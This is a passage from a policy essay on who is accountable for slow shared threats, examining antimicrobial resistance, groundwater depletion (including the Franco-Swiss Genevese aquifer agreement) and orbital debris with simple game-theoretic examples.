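Perhaps agencies leave shared threats alone because action is expensive or hurts powerful people. Boin and colleagues allow for this when they say that a society may recognise a creeping crisis but choose to live with it and treat only its occasional outbreaks. Cheap antibiotics benefit farmers and meat eaters now. If those groups can defeat any serious restriction, giving more agencies the power to propose one would make little difference, and with a clear mandate the public would only know which agency to blame. Groningen fits this explanation better than any theory about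 shared credit, because the state earned money from the gas extraction that caused the earthquakes.

In the invented example from the regulatory commons, credit was worth 30 to a sole agency and 6 to each of five. If the burden of acting is below 6, even an agency that shares the credit will act. If it is above 30, even a sole agency will not. Who holds the mandate therefore matters only when the burden is between 6 and 30. The rival explanation is, in effect, that the burden is above 30 for most serious slow threats.

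That claim is plausible for threats tied to a large industry, but it overlooks that an owner also has a duty to act and must answer for neglecting it. If a court or parliament can impose a penalty worth 15, a sole agency will act at any cost up to 45. A mandate that grants only powers would change little when the cost of acting is above 30, while one that also imposes accountability might change a good deal. Opponents of action will therefore try to keep the duty weak.

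The most direct evidence for separating the two explanations would come from places that moved scattered powers into one body while the cost of action and the strength of its opponents stayed the same. If action increased more there than in similar places that did not reorganize their agencies, fragmentation was an obstacle. A second test looks at cases where the cost changed but the mandates did not. If a cheap substitute for a harmful drug appears and the same scattered agencies promptly restrict the drug, cost was holding them back. This test is weaker than it looks, because a fall in cost can also move a case from the middle range to the bottom one.

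Internal records would also help show whether fragmentation or conflict of interest is the cause. Fragmentation would probably leave letters passing the matter from agency to agency and few finished proposals, while conflict of interest would probably leave finished proposals that a minister or an industry blocked. The proposals are better evidence than officials' explanations, because officials who are afraid of a fight have a motive to claim they lack jurisdiction.

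The cases so far support different conclusions. Governments gave the EU strong powers over large banks once they feared the cost of another failure, which suggests that the mandate followed from their interests. Comparing outcomes before and after a reform can therefore mislead, because a government that creates a single responsible body has often recently decided to take the threat seriously and might have acted anyway. The most convincing cases would be those where governments merged powers for an unrelated reason, such as a general reshuffle of ministries.

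## Who is responsible for antimicrobial resistance?

Antimicrobial resistance is a good case for telling scattered responsibility apart from other obstacles, because some users of antimicrobials have cut back sharply and others barely at all. These drugs kill microbes or stop them growing. They include antibiotics, which act on bacteria, and drugs against viruses, fungi and parasites. A microbe is resistant when it survives a drug that used to work against it.

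### How resistance arises and spreads

In a large population of bacteria, a few may carry a gene that protects them from a particular antibiotic. The drug kills the rest, and the survivors multiply. They can also pass the gene to other bacteria, as happens with *mcr-1*, which protects against colistin. Even correct use of an antibiotic therefore favours resistant strains, and unnecessary use does so without helping the patient. The National Audit Office, which examines government spending for Parliament, found that about 20 per cent of antibiotic prescriptions in primary care in England are inappropriate (*Investigation into how government is addressing antimicrobial resistance*, 2025).

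Farm animals excrete between 30 and 90 per cent of the antibiotics they receive, and people excrete a similar share. Sewage and manure carry these residues into rivers and soil, along with bacteria that are already resistant. The bacteria reach people through food, water and direct contact, and travellers can take them abroad without being ill. The economist Lord O'Neill led a British government review of resistance from 2014 to 2016. He told MPs that Denmark had done more than other countries to reduce antibiotic use on its farms but was still exposed to resistance from elsewhere (Public Accounts Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025).

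### How many people it kills

Researchers count deaths linked to resistance in two ways. The narrow count covers deaths that resistance caused, where the patient would have survived if the usual drugs had worked. The wider count covers all deaths associated with resistance, including those of patients who had a resistant infection but might have died even if the drugs had worked.

An analysis published in *The Lancet* in 2024 estimated that bacterial resistance caused 1.14 million deaths worldwide in 2021 and was associated with 4.71 million. It forecast that by 2050 resistance would cause 1.91 million deaths a year, about two-thirds more, and be associated with 8.22 million, about three-quarters more. For the UK, the National Audit Office reports 7,600 deaths a year caused by resistance and 35,200 associated with it.

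All these figures come from models, because nobody can observe whether a particular patient would have lived if the drug had worked. Laboratory records are also sparse in many of the poorer countries where resistance is most common. The forecasts depend on what happens to health care, sanitation and drug development over 25 years. The recent trend is also open to dispute. Lord O'Neill told the Public Accounts Committee he was surprised by new data showing that the situation was fairly stable in rich countries but deteriorating dramatically in emerging ones. David Partridge, a microbiologist at the Sheffield hospitals, said at the same hearing that he was seeing more and more infections with few treatment options left.

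### Four organisations and a declaration

Four international organisations share the work on antimicrobial resistance. The WHO deals with human health, the Food and Agriculture Organization with food and farming, the World Organisation for Animal Health with animal disease, and the UN Environment Programme with pollution. They can advise governments, set standards and collect data, but none of them can order a government to restrict a drug. In 2015 the WHO's Global Action Plan recommended that every country publish a national plan. The following year, 193 countries signed a UN declaration on resistance.

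UN member states adopted a second declaration in September 2024. It contains 40 commitments and a target for 2030, according to the UK government's one-year progress report, *UK 2024 to 2029 antimicrobial resistance national action plan* (2025). The target is to cut annual deaths associated with bacterial resistance by 10 per cent from the 2019 figure of 4.95 million, to about 4.46 million. The estimate for 2021 was already almost halfway to that level. The drop may not be progress, because the two figures come from separate analyses and the measures against Covid-19 also held back other infections for a time.

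The declaration also includes a pledge to set up an independent scientific panel by 2025 to give governments evidence-based guidance. The UK championed the idea, and its September 2025 progress report still described the panel as a pledge. Even a good panel would supply only information, which is one part of the means an owner needs.

None of these arrangements counts as an owner under the four-part test. The target is global, so no government has its own figure to meet. Each organisation answers for its own field to its member states, whose hospitals and farms use the drugs. Lord O'Neill, who worked on the 2016 declaration, told the MPs that it had not led to the "promised land". He had come to think the G20 was more important, because its members produce 85 per cent of the world's output and can pay for what they decide. He said the UK had once got resistance onto the G20's agenda, but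 it had since disappeared from the agenda.

### Nine problems with different remedies

Researchers often describe resistance as a "tragedy of the commons", in which everyone overuses a shared resource. The pills are private property, but their effectiveness is a common-pool resource, because it is hard to stop anyone using it up and each use may leave less for others. Weldon, Liddell and colleagues (2024) accept this description in *Analyzing antimicrobial resistance as a series of collective action problems* but find it too narrow, because preserving existing drugs is only one of the tasks. Somebody also has to invent new drugs, get them to the people who need them and prevent infections.

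For each task, they ask what kind of good is at stake, whether the difficulty lies in providing it or in using it, and what each party gains by cooperating or holding back. They identify nine problems of five types.

| Type of problem | Where it arises | Why parties hold back | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons dilemma | Conserving existing drugs | The user gains and everyone shares the loss | Enforced limits on use |
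| Volunteer's dilemma | Inventing new antimicrobials; inventing tests, alternative treatments and surveillance methods | One party pays and everyone benefits | Sharing the cost |
| Weakest link | Access to antimicrobials; access to tests and alternative treatments; infection prevention; basic surveillance | Some countries cannot afford the minimum | Money and expertise from richer countries |
| Pure coordination | Choosing a common format for surveillance data | Nobody knows which format the others will use | An agreed standard |
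| Stag hunt | Getting countries to switch to that format | Switching is costly and pays only if the others switch too | Assurance that the others will switch |

Two small games show why the remedies differ. In the commons dilemma that Weldon and colleagues use as an example, two countries each get a payoff of 3 if both restrict their use of antibiotics and 1 if neither does. If only one restricts its use, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. So each country does better by using the drugs freely, whatever the other does. A penalty of more than 2 for free use would reverse this, since 5 minus the penalty would then be less than 3.

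In a weakest-link game between two countries, each gets 2 if both make a high effort. A country that makes a low effort gets 1 whatever the other does, and a country that makes a high effort alone gets 0. A country that expects the other to make a high effort therefore has good reason to do the same. But if the other is too poor to make a high effort, a penalty won't help. The richer country could instead pay some of its partner's costs. If this enabled the partner to make a high effort, the richer country's payoff would rise from 1 to 2, so any contribution below 1 would be worth making.

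Access to medicine is a weakest-link problem of this kind. Weldon and colleagues cite an estimate that 5.7 million people a year die of infections that existing antimicrobials might have cured, several times as many as resistance kills. Poor access also increases resistance, because untreated infections spread and people who can't get a full course take too little to kill all the bacteria.

The tasks can also conflict. Strict conservation shrinks the market for new drugs and may keep them from patients, while easy access without controls speeds up resistance. A body responsible for only one task can therefore make another harder, which is a reason to give someone responsibility for the overall result.

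Weldon and colleagues concede that their method treats people as rational and leaves out culture and habit, and that an efficient solution can be unfair. Four of the nine problems are weakest-link problems, so the exact count matters less than the finding that the remedies require different powers. Conserving drugs requires someone who can impose limits on doctors and farmers, while a shared data format requires little more than meeting to agree on it.

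### Who pays for new antibiotics?

Good medical practice keeps sales of new antibiotics low, because doctors hold a new drug in reserve for infections that nothing else will cure and use it as briefly as possible. A company may spend over $1 billion and up to 15 years developing a new antibiotic, so it has more reason to work on drugs for chronic conditions, which patients take for years. Between 1928 and 1987, scientists discovered all but one of the classes of antibiotic now in use, according to the National Audit Office.

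The National Health Service (NHS) is trying to change this by paying for some antibiotics by subscription. It pays the company a fixed annual fee based on the drug's value to public health, regardless of how much of it doctors use. After a pilot with two drugs, NHS England invited bids for contracts worth up to £20 million a year per drug and an estimated £1.9 billion in total over 16 years. In September 2025, the UK government expected to offer contracts in spring 2026.

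Weldon and colleagues treat the search for new drugs as a volunteer's dilemma, in which one or a few countries or companies can do the job for everyone. The British scheme suggests that one country is not enough. The UK makes up only 3 per cent of the world market, and even a drug that earned the scheme's top fee for all 16 years would bring in £320 million, well under half of $1 billion. Dr Partridge, who sat on the panel that helped develop the scheme, told the MPs that other countries would have to follow to make it large enough economically. Developing a drug is therefore more like a collection that achieves nothing until contributions reach a minimum sum.

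Weldon and colleagues propose a remedy that would suit such a collection well. Countries would pay compulsory contributions based on their wealth or their use of antimicrobials. One model is the fund that developed countries pay into under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on the ozone layer. Lord O'Neill similarly wants G20 members to contribute in proportion to their GDP. Both schemes need someone with the authority to collect the money, and contributions are currently voluntary.

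### The British plan and its results

The UK has had five-year plans against antimicrobial resistance since 2013, and an academic review of 114 countries ranked its plan for 2019 to 2024 third. The Department of Health and Social Care, NHS England and the UK Health Security Agency cover human health. The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) covers farm animals and the environment, and the Food Standards Agency covers food. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own programmes. Although several departments and agencies share the work, 96 per cent of the £567 million the government allocated to the programme from 2020–21 to 2023–24 went to the health department and its agencies, and 3 per cent went to Defra.

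The 2019 plan set five numerical targets, of which the government met one, a year late.

| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| Halve bloodstream infections with Gram-negative bacteria, such as *E. coli*, that patients catch through health care, from 2016–17 to 2023–24 | Down 1.5% |
| Cut certain drug-resistant infections in people by 10% from 2018 to 2025 | Up 13% by 2023 |
| Cut antibiotic use in people by 15% from 2014 to 2024 | Down 6% by 2023 |
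| Cut antibiotic use in food-producing animals by 25% from 2016 to 2020 | Down 22.6% by 2020; target met in 2021 |
| Be able to report by 2024 how many prescriptions a diagnostic test or decision tool supports | Not achieved |

The plan also contained 128 other commitments for the two departments, none with a formal deadline. By January 2024 the departments had completed seven.

Scattered responsibility cannot explain most of these failures. The worst results were in human infections, where one department was responsible and, with its agencies, had nearly all the money. Officials told the Audit Office that they had based the Gram-negative target on earlier success against MRSA, a resistant bacterium that spreads in hospitals. But Gram-negative bacteria live mainly in the gut and respond less to the usual hygiene measures, and little is still known about what works against them. The pandemic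 and an ageing population also worsened the results.

The best result came from farming, although Defra had only £16 million over the four years and relied largely on persuasion. Sales of antibiotics for food-producing animals fell from 62 milligrams per kilogram of livestock in 2014 to 26 in 2023. The industry had set up a taskforce early on, and farmers voluntarily gave up much of their preventive use. Some of these cuts were quick and easy to make, and sales stopped falling in 2023. The current plan has no target for animals. Defra said it was waiting for an industry alliance to publish new targets, which the government would endorse if they were ambitious enough. A voluntary alliance does not answer to Parliament, so it is unclear who would have to explain a rise in sales.

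Divided responsibility seems to matter most for sewage. Water companies run the treatment works, Ofwat regulates their investment, Defra makes the policy, and the NHS treats the infections. The 2019 plan gave Defra six environmental commitments. When the programme's board assessed progress in early 2024, Defra submitted no report on three of them and said it would need more resources to manage its environmental commitments. An independent evaluation found hardly any baseline data on resistance in wastewater, and found that conflicting opinions and a lack of funds had held up policy. Neither the 2019 plan nor its successor has a numerical target for the environment. Water companies are due to spend £12 billion on reducing sewage spills between 2025 and 2030, which may slow resistance as a side effect.

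### The proposal for a dedicated minister

The plan for 2024 to 2029 has 30 commitments, which officials have split into 503 deliverables. Each deliverable has an owner, though only in the everyday sense of the word. Two boards oversee delivery, one for human health and one for animals, plants, food and the environment, and a strategy board sits above them. Each board meets twice a year. The plan does not provide for the delivery bodies to move money between their budgets. If cleaner sewage would prevent more resistance than another hospital programme, the boards could not easily shift the funds to it.

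Ministerial responsibility is also shared. Caulfield (2024), a health minister, announced the plan jointly with the minister for biosecurity in a written statement to Parliament, *Wednesday 8th May 2024*. AMR Insights' *The UK's antimicrobial resistance response faces substantial barriers* summarises the argument that the response is disorganised because three departments (health, environment and foreign affairs) hold different parts of the problem. The proposed remedy is a minister with a dedicated portfolio, for instance in the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government. Hospital Pharmacy Europe reports that the British Society for Antimicrobial Chemotherapy has also called for a named minister, and for an independent body to oversee the plan and publish a progress report every year.

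Ministers have answered questions about responsibility by pointing to existing arrangements. When asked who would be responsible for creating a national action plan on resistance, the health minister Ashley Dalton replied that a cross-government plan already existed, according to *Antimicrobials* (2025), Parallel Parliament's record of parliamentary questions. Parallel Parliament also records that Baroness Merron cited the plan's eight implementation programmes in response to a question about central management of the risk. Neither question was about a dedicated minister, so the replies are only indirect evidence of the government's view on having one.

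A dedicated minister would probably help most with sewage, where several bodies are each waiting for money or data from the others. But without control over part of Defra's budget, the minister could only ask them to act. The minister would help less with hospital infections, where the main obstacle is limited knowledge of what works.

### Who answers for the total?

In the UK, the health department comes closest to owning antimicrobial resistance. It has most of the money, the delivery bodies report to it, and its officials must answer to Parliament. But its duty is weak because it rests on a plan that the government can rewrite. In 2022 the government dropped the target of halving Gram-negative infections, and the current plan aims only to keep them at or below their 2019–20 level. The department's authority also does not extend to farms or sewage works.

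Formally, the government as a whole has all the necessary powers at home and answers to Parliament for using them, but this has little effect unless somebody checks the overall results and asks about them. The Audit Office and the Public Accounts Committee did so in 2025. In a corporate report, the UK Health Security Agency describes their inquiries as "high-level accountability and assurance exercises". Both bodies can embarrass a department and recommend changes, but they cannot run the programme. The government's own progress report that year consisted mainly of case studies. It gave figures for prescriptions but did not compare the number of infections with the plan's targets.

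How the government classifies risks may also weaken the pressure to act. It lists resistance as one of 26 chronic risks, separate from the acute risks that need an emergency response, much as Boin and Lodge separate risk management from crisis management. The two departments at first feared that the label would make resistance less visible and cost them funding, but later told the Audit Office they thought this unlikely. By February 2025 no national emergency exercise had included resistance. That June the Public Accounts Committee warned that the country would struggle to scale up its response if resistant infections became an epidemic (The Pharmaceutical Journal, *UK would struggle with emergency response to antimicrobial infection epidemic, MPs warn*, 2025).

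Even a British minister with full power over hospitals, farms and sewage would control only a small part of the threat. Resistant bacteria would still arrive from countries where patients buy antibiotics over the counter because they can't get to a doctor. Those countries' governments answer at most to their own citizens, and no organisation is accountable for the number of deaths worldwide.

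## Who is responsible for groundwater that many users and states draw on?

Groundwater levels are falling in many parts of the world, even where the whole supply lies inside one country. This is happening even though it should be easier to make somebody responsible for groundwater than for resistant bacteria, which travel with people, animals and food. Groundwater mostly stays under the same fields and towns, and anyone looking for its users can start with the wells.

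### How one user's pumping affects the others

An aquifer is a body of porous rock, sand or gravel saturated with water, as the ETH Board's *Groundwater levels are sinking ever faster around the world* explains. Rain or river water seeps in, moves through the pores and comes out at springs and wells. A pump lowers the water around its own well first. If the pumps together remove more water than seeps in, the level eventually falls across the whole aquifer. Every user then has to pump from deeper, including those who have pumped very little.

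The damage from overpumping appears late because the aquifer holds so much water. If the water table is 20 metres below ground and falls by half a metre a year, a village well 30 metres deep will run dry after 20 years, while a farm's 100-metre well could last another 140. The people with the shallowest wells suffer first, even if others did most of the pumping.

Water levels in wells don't always reveal the effects of heavy pumping. An aquifer can draw in water from a nearby river, so that its level holds steady while the river shrinks. Other effects, such as sinking land or seawater seeping in near the coast, may appear only after years of pumping. Aquifers recover slowly in dry regions, where little rain reaches them.

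### How fast the water is falling

Until recently nobody had put the world's well records together. *Rapid groundwater decline and some cases of recovery in aquifers globally* (Jasechko, Seybold and colleagues, 2024) compiled measurements from about 170,000 monitoring wells in more than 40 countries, which account for about 75 per cent of the groundwater people pump. The researchers calculated a trend since 2000 for each well with records spanning at least eight years. For each of 1,693 aquifer systems, they used the median trend among its wells.

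The water level fell by more than 10 centimetres a year in 36 per cent of these systems, and by more than half a metre a year in 12 per cent. It rose by more than 10 centimetres a year in only 6 per cent. Rapid decline was most common under farmland in dry regions, which fits the estimate that irrigation uses 70 per cent of the groundwater pumped.

For 542 of the systems, the records were long enough to compare the period since 2000 with the two decades before.

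| 1980–2000 | 2000–2022 | Share of the 542 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Falling | Falling faster | 30% |
| Falling | Falling more slowly | 20% |
| Falling | Rising | 16% |
| Rising | Rising | 13% |
| Rising | Falling | 21% |

About 12.5 per cent of the systems would have been in the first row by chance alone. More than 80 per cent of the systems in that row had less rain after 2000 than before, so pumping may not be the only cause. Drought also makes farmers pump more, so the effects of drought and pumping are hard to separate.

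Some aquifers have recovered. Around Bangkok, groundwater levels fell in the late twentieth century, then rose after the authorities introduced pumping fees and well licences. Levels also rose in Iran's Abbas-e Sharghi basin after engineers diverted water there from a dam, and west of Tucson, Arizona, after managers began refilling the aquifer artificially. But diversion and refilling need spare water from elsewhere, and of these three aquifers, only Bangkok's recovered through rules on pumping. Recovery also tends to be slow. On average, levels fell 20 centimetres a year in the declining aquifers and rose 5 centimetres a year in the rising ones, so at those rates it takes four years to regain the water level lost in one.

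The sample is not random, and many countries are missing because Jasechko and colleagues could not obtain their data. Some monitoring wells may also have dropped out of the records because they ran dry, which would make groundwater loss look less severe than it is.

Satellites can cover some of the missing countries, though only coarsely. *Reconstruction of Global Groundwater Storage Anomaly from GRACE Satellite Gravimetry* (2026) finds that a few regions account for most of the significant groundwater loss worldwide. Two of them are in the United States, California's Central Valley and the southern High Plains. The others are the North China Plain, the plains of the Indus and Ganges, the edge of the Caspian Sea, and the Middle East. The study also concludes that uncorrected satellite data understate the rate of loss. The North China Plain and the two American regions each lie within one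 country, so national borders cannot fully explain the loss.

A United Nations report of January 2026 described the problem as "water bankruptcy". It warned that overuse had left some rivers, lakes and aquifers beyond repair or too costly to restore, according to The National's *UN water summit to be held every three years* (2026).

### Two countries and one aquifer

Suppose two countries share an aquifer, and each decides whether to pump one more unit of water. The unit is worth 10 to the country that pumps it, but pumping it lowers the water level for both, and each loses 6 as a result. The table shows each country's net gain or loss, with country A's listed first.

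| | B leaves the water | B pumps |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves the water | 0, 0 | −6, 4 |
| A pumps | 4, −6 | −2, −2 |

If B leaves the water alone, A gains 4 by pumping. If B pumps, A loses 6 by holding back but only 2 by pumping too. Either way, A is better off by 4 if it pumps, and the same is true of B. So both pump and both lose 2, although neither would have lost anything if both had left the water alone. Conserving antibiotics involves the same trap.

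A single owner of the whole aquifer would bear the full cost of 12, and so would leave the unit in the ground. A fee of 6 per unit, equal to the damage to the neighbour, would have the same effect. It would still allow uses worth more than the total damage. For example, a town that valued the unit at 15 would pay the fee and have a net gain of 3.

The trap gets worse with more users. If one farmer's pumping does 12 in damage and twelve farmers share that damage equally, he bears only 1 of it and gains 9 by pumping. This can happen within a single country, so two governments that agree to save water must still persuade their own farmers to do so.

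Delay can hide the loss altogether. If the damage arrives in 20 years and governments discount the future at 5 per cent a year, they count damage of 6 as only about 2.3 today. When both countries pump, each then seems to gain about 5.5, so neither would have a reason to negotiate. The people who will need the water in 20 years have no say in the decision.

### Is managing the pumping worth the trouble?

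The example assumes that the damage is large. In 1980 the economists Gisser and Sánchez argued that, for a large aquifer, farmers pumping without regulation would do almost as well as under an ideal plan. If they were right, the lack of an owner would matter little, because an owner could not improve much on what farmers already do.

They argue that farmers eventually cut back without being told to, because each cubic metre costs more to pump as the water level falls. The harm farmers do to one another in the meantime may be small. Lifting a cubic metre ten metres further takes about 0.07 kilowatt-hours if the pump is 40 per cent efficient, which costs less than one cent at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A modest fee would also barely reduce pumping by farmers who need the water for their crops.

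A simplified calculation shows how little a plan might then achieve. Suppose farmers pump 100 million cubic metres a year, and each cubic metre costs the other users 1 cent. A fee of 1 cent per cubic metre leads the farmers to pump 1 million cubic metres less. Each cubic metre they don't pump saves the other users 1 cent but loses the farmers half a cent on average, after pumping costs. The net gain is half a cent per cubic metre, or $5,000 a year in total, which would hardly pay for one inspector.

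The result depends heavily on what counts as damage. If each cubic metre pumped caused 10 cents of damage, and farmers responded proportionally to a 10-cent fee, they would pump 10 million cubic metres less, at an average net gain of 5 cents per cubic metre. The total gain would be $500,000, a hundred times the gain if the damage were a tenth as large.

Most replies to Gisser and Sánchez question whether their model leaves out something important. Brill and Burness (1994), in *Planning versus competitive rates of groundwater pumping*, pointed out that the result seems to contradict the common view that users will deplete many aquifers too early. Martin (2011), in *Is the gain from a groundwater management policy insignificant?*, notes that the result applies to a fixed number of users, whereas in practice new farmers may arrive and drill. *Is the Gisser and Sanchez model too simple* challenges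 the assumption that pumping costs rise in a straight line as the water level falls. It also criticizes the model for giving no value to water left in the ground, where it may feed springs and wetlands.

Bierkens, van Beek and Wanders (2024) tested the last point on all the major areas irrigated with groundwater. Utrecht University's *Optimal groundwater pumping strategies that include surface water* describes how they added rivers and environmental damage to the older theory. In most of these areas, controlled pumping brought higher economic benefits than competition, provided that environmental costs were counted. This condition matters because much of the damage to rivers and wetlands falls on people who don't own a pump. A farmers' association could therefore manage an aquifer well for its members and still have no reason to count these costs.

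### Water, farm and energy ministries

In Gisser and Sánchez's model, farmers cut back because pumping gets more expensive, which assumes they pay for the electricity. In India, several states supply power for farm pumps free or well below cost. The pump described above uses about 0.2 kilowatt-hours to lift a cubic metre of water from 30 metres and 0.4 from 60. That doubles the cost per cubic metre for a farmer who pays by the meter, but a farmer with free power pays nothing at either depth and can keep pumping as long as the supply is on and the well reaches the water.

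For farmers who pump with electricity, its price is in effect the price of groundwater. Water officials can measure the falling water level and perhaps license wells, but they do not set that price. Energy officials deal with tariffs and power companies' finances, and agriculture officials want large harvests. Each department may do its own job well while the water keeps falling, an example of the selective perception that Bach, Wegrich and Lodge describe. If the energy department raised the tariff, it would face angry farmers, while the water department would probably get any credit for saving the aquifer.

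These departments nevertheless belong to the same state government, which could overrule them all. Its head could start charging for electricity tomorrow if she chose to. The main obstacle here, as in Groningen, is a lack of political will, although divided responsibility gives the government an excuse. Farmers would feel the charge at once and vote on it at the next election, while the benefit to the aquifer might take many years to show.

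A less painful reform would pay farmers the value of the subsidy in cash and charge them the full price, so anyone who pumped less would keep the money they saved. It would need meters on the pumps and cooperation from at least the energy and finance departments.

### What international law requires

When an aquifer crosses a border, no single government has authority over all the ministries involved, so the states have to reach an agreement. Asadullah reports in *Shared Aquifers, Border Hotspots*, a United Nations University article of October 2026, that only 11 per cent of countries with shared aquifers formally cooperate on them and under 5 per cent have a treaty. Depletion in these aquifers clusters near the borders. This is roughly what we would expect from the two-country example, but it does not prove that neighbours are racing to pump the water, because farmland or rivers may also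 lie there.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of lawyers that develops international law, took up the subject in 2002. An early report by its special rapporteur, Chusei Yamada, covered the duties not to cause harm, to cooperate and to exchange data regularly. In 2008 the Commission adopted 19 draft articles and suggested that the UN General Assembly first take note of them and encourage neighbouring states to make their own arrangements, and later consider a binding convention.

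The Assembly took the first step that December and has put off the second ever since. The International Law Commission's *Shared natural resources (Law of transboundary aquifers)* lists further resolutions in 2011, 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. In those since 2013, the Assembly has commended the articles to governments as guidance and put the subject back on its agenda for three or four years later. The subject was due back in 2026, when the Assembly's legal committee was to meet from 5 October to 20 November, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)*.

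Some governments have reasons for keeping the rules on shared aquifers as non-binding guidance. Bigge (2022), in *U.S. Remarks at a Meeting of the Sixth Committee*, argued that the issues differ greatly from one aquifer to another and that arrangements made for each context work best. This is a fair point about the details, since a rule that suits a gravel bed refilled by a river may not suit a desert aquifer. It is a less convincing reason to have no binding duties at all, because so few states have made such arrangements.

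A convention would create a duty to act, the first of the four conditions of ownership, but it would leave open who had the authority and the means. The UN's new series of water conferences will do even less to establish ownership. Governments had already planned conferences for 2026 and 2028, and in November 2026 the General Assembly decided to hold one every three years from 2031. The National reports that the 2023 conference produced about 700 commitments, all voluntary.

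### The Genevese aquifer

One of the few working agreements covers an aquifer under Geneva and neighbouring France. The aquifer now provides nearly 20 per cent of the region's drinking water through ten Swiss wells and three French ones. Between 1960 and 1980, users took out as much as 14 million cubic metres in a year, and the water level fell by more than 7 to 9 metres, according to the International Association of Hydrogeologists (IAH, 2026). Natural recharge, mainly from the river Arve, replaces only about 8 million cubic metres a year.

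In 1978 the canton of Geneva and the French prefecture of Haute-Savoie agreed to manage the Genevese aquifer together. Geneva built a station that takes water from the Arve, cleans it and lets it seep into the ground. The original terms included a joint inventory of all existing waterworks (International Water Law Project, *Arrangement on the Protection, Utilization, and Recharge of the Franko-Swiss Genevese Aquifer*). The parties renewed the agreement in 2008 and replaced it in 2025.

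The Canton of Geneva's *Convention relative à la protection, à l’utilisation, à la réalimentation* (2024) sets out the current rules. Swiss users may pump up to 12.5 million cubic metres a year and French users up to 5 million. Each side announces how much it expects to pump and may deviate by 10 per cent as long as it stays below its maximum. A technical committee adds up the forecasts and decides how much river water the recharge station should put into the ground. Every well has a meter, and both sides share their readings each quarter. If everyone pumped the maximum, the station would have to supply about 9.5 million cubic metres a year, which is more than the natural recharge.

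The parties changed their cost-sharing formula because the old one had an awkward side effect. Under the International Water Law Project's *Convention on the Protection, Utilisation, Recharge and Monitoring* (2008), the French paid nothing for the first 2 million cubic metres they pumped. To find the French share of the station's costs, the parties divided the rest of the French pumping by the amount all users pumped beyond natural recharge, which they put at 7.5 million cubic metres.

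Suppose the French pumped 4 million cubic metres and the Swiss 12 million. The French would then pay for 2 million out of 8.5 million, or about 24 per cent of the costs. If the Swiss cut their pumping to 8 million and the French changed nothing, the French share would rise to 2 million out of 4.5 million, or 44 per cent. The agreement capped the share at about 27 per cent, but the French bill still depended on how much the Swiss pumped.

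French users now pay 0.10 Swiss francs for every cubic metre they pump, and normally at least 200,000 francs a year. Their charge does not depend on how much the Swiss pump, and Swiss users cover the remaining costs. In the Canton of Geneva's *La collaboration transfrontalière autour de l’eau mise à l’honneur* (2025), the partners describe the new system as fairer and call it a common pot.

A joint commission oversees all this, and it comes closer to owning its threat than any international body concerned with antimicrobial resistance. The convention makes it responsible for ensuring the aquifer's long-term survival and lets it set a yearly programme for using the water. It has data, experts and a recharge station. Its authority is limited, because each side's authorities still decide on new wells and the convention prescribes no penalty for pumping too much. The commission's members answer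 to the local governments that appoint them, and disputes go to conciliation.

When the parties drafted the new convention, the station, the system's most important piece of equipment, had been out of service since 2017, and they had to adjust the French payments in the meantime. Grand Genève, the cross-border metropolitan area, reports that contaminants such as perchlorate, left by activities that ended decades ago, now severely restrict the use of strategic groundwater in the region, including this aquifer. The commission can propose remedies for pollution to the responsible authorities, but it cannot order the authorities to carry them out.

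In Swissinfo's *What it takes to preserve groundwater across borders in Geneva*, Gabriel de los Cobos, a hydrogeologist who has written about the aquifer's management, gives two reasons for its success. Local authorities knew their own water supply better than national ones would have, and nobody spoke of the water as Swiss or French. Geneva's circumstances were also unusually favourable. The aquifer has thirteen wells and a river to refill it, and a rich canton was willing to build the station and pay most of its costs. On the plains of the Indus and Ganges, by contrast, a commission would have to deal with millions of farmers, many of whom pay little or nothing for the power that runs their pumps.

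## Who is responsible for debris in orbit?

A satellite is much easier to trace to a responsible party than a resistant bacterium or a falling water table. Launching states keep registers of what they put into space, and international law makes each state responsible for its own satellites, including those of private companies. AI systems, like satellites, have identifiable makers. Yet the orbits around the Earth are getting more dangerous, and no one is accountable for their overall condition.

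Space debris is any human-made object in orbit that no longer works. It includes dead satellites, spent rocket stages and the fragments left when either breaks up. Objects in low orbits travel at more than seven kilometres a second, so even a piece the size of a marble can wreck a satellite.

### How much is in orbit

In November 2026, the European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) reported about 47,360 tracked objects in orbit. About 15,800 of them were working satellites, and about 3,800 were satellites that had stopped working. ESA also estimates that there are 1.5 million pieces of debris between 1 and 10 centimetres across. Most of these are too small to track, so satellite operators cannot dodge them.

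More than half of the tracked objects are in low Earth orbit, the region up to 2,000 kilometres above the ground. Traffic there is growing quickly because companies are launching constellations, large groups of satellites that work together. The May edition of the agency's yearly space environment report, ESA (2026), counted more than 4,300 new satellites in low orbit in 2025 and only 24 in geostationary orbit, the ring about 36,000 kilometres up where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator.

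According to the same report, about a quarter of tracked objects (11,087 of 44,964) could not be matched to any launch at the end of 2025. Nearly all of these were in higher orbits. Only 45 of the 25,060 objects that stay in low orbit were unidentified. Large debris in the busiest region therefore nearly always has a known origin, but small fragments usually don't.

### How debris can create more debris

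In 1978 Donald Kessler described how collisions could start a chain reaction in which the fragments of one collision cause the next. A simple equation shows how this can happen:

dN/dt = L − N/T + kN²

Here *N* is the number of objects in orbit, and d*N*/d*t* is the change in that number per year. Launches add *L* objects each year. An object stays up for an average of *T* years before the thin upper air drags it down, so *N*/*T* objects come down each year.

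The last term, *kN*², is the number of fragments that collisions add. *N* is squared because the number of pairs of objects that could collide grows roughly with the square of the number of objects. Ten objects form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. The constant *k* combines the chance that two objects collide in a given year with the number of fragments a collision produces.

If launches stop, *L* is zero, but the number of objects still grows when *kN*² is larger than *N*/*T*, that is, when *N* is larger than 1/(*kT*). If, for example, *T* is 100 years and *k* is 0.000001 a year, the threshold is 10,000 objects. With 9,000 objects, drag removes 90 a year and collisions add 81, so the number falls. With 12,000, drag removes 120 a year and collisions add 144, so the number grows.

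Continued launches make the orbit less stable. With these values, drag outpaces collisions by the widest margin at 5,000 objects, when drag removes 50 a year and collisions add 25. The orbit can therefore absorb at most 25 new objects a year. If one country adds 16 a year to an empty orbit, the number levels off at 2,000. If a second country does the same, together they add 32 a year, and the number grows without limit. Each programme would be safe on its own, so an inspector who examined them separately would find nothing wrong with either.

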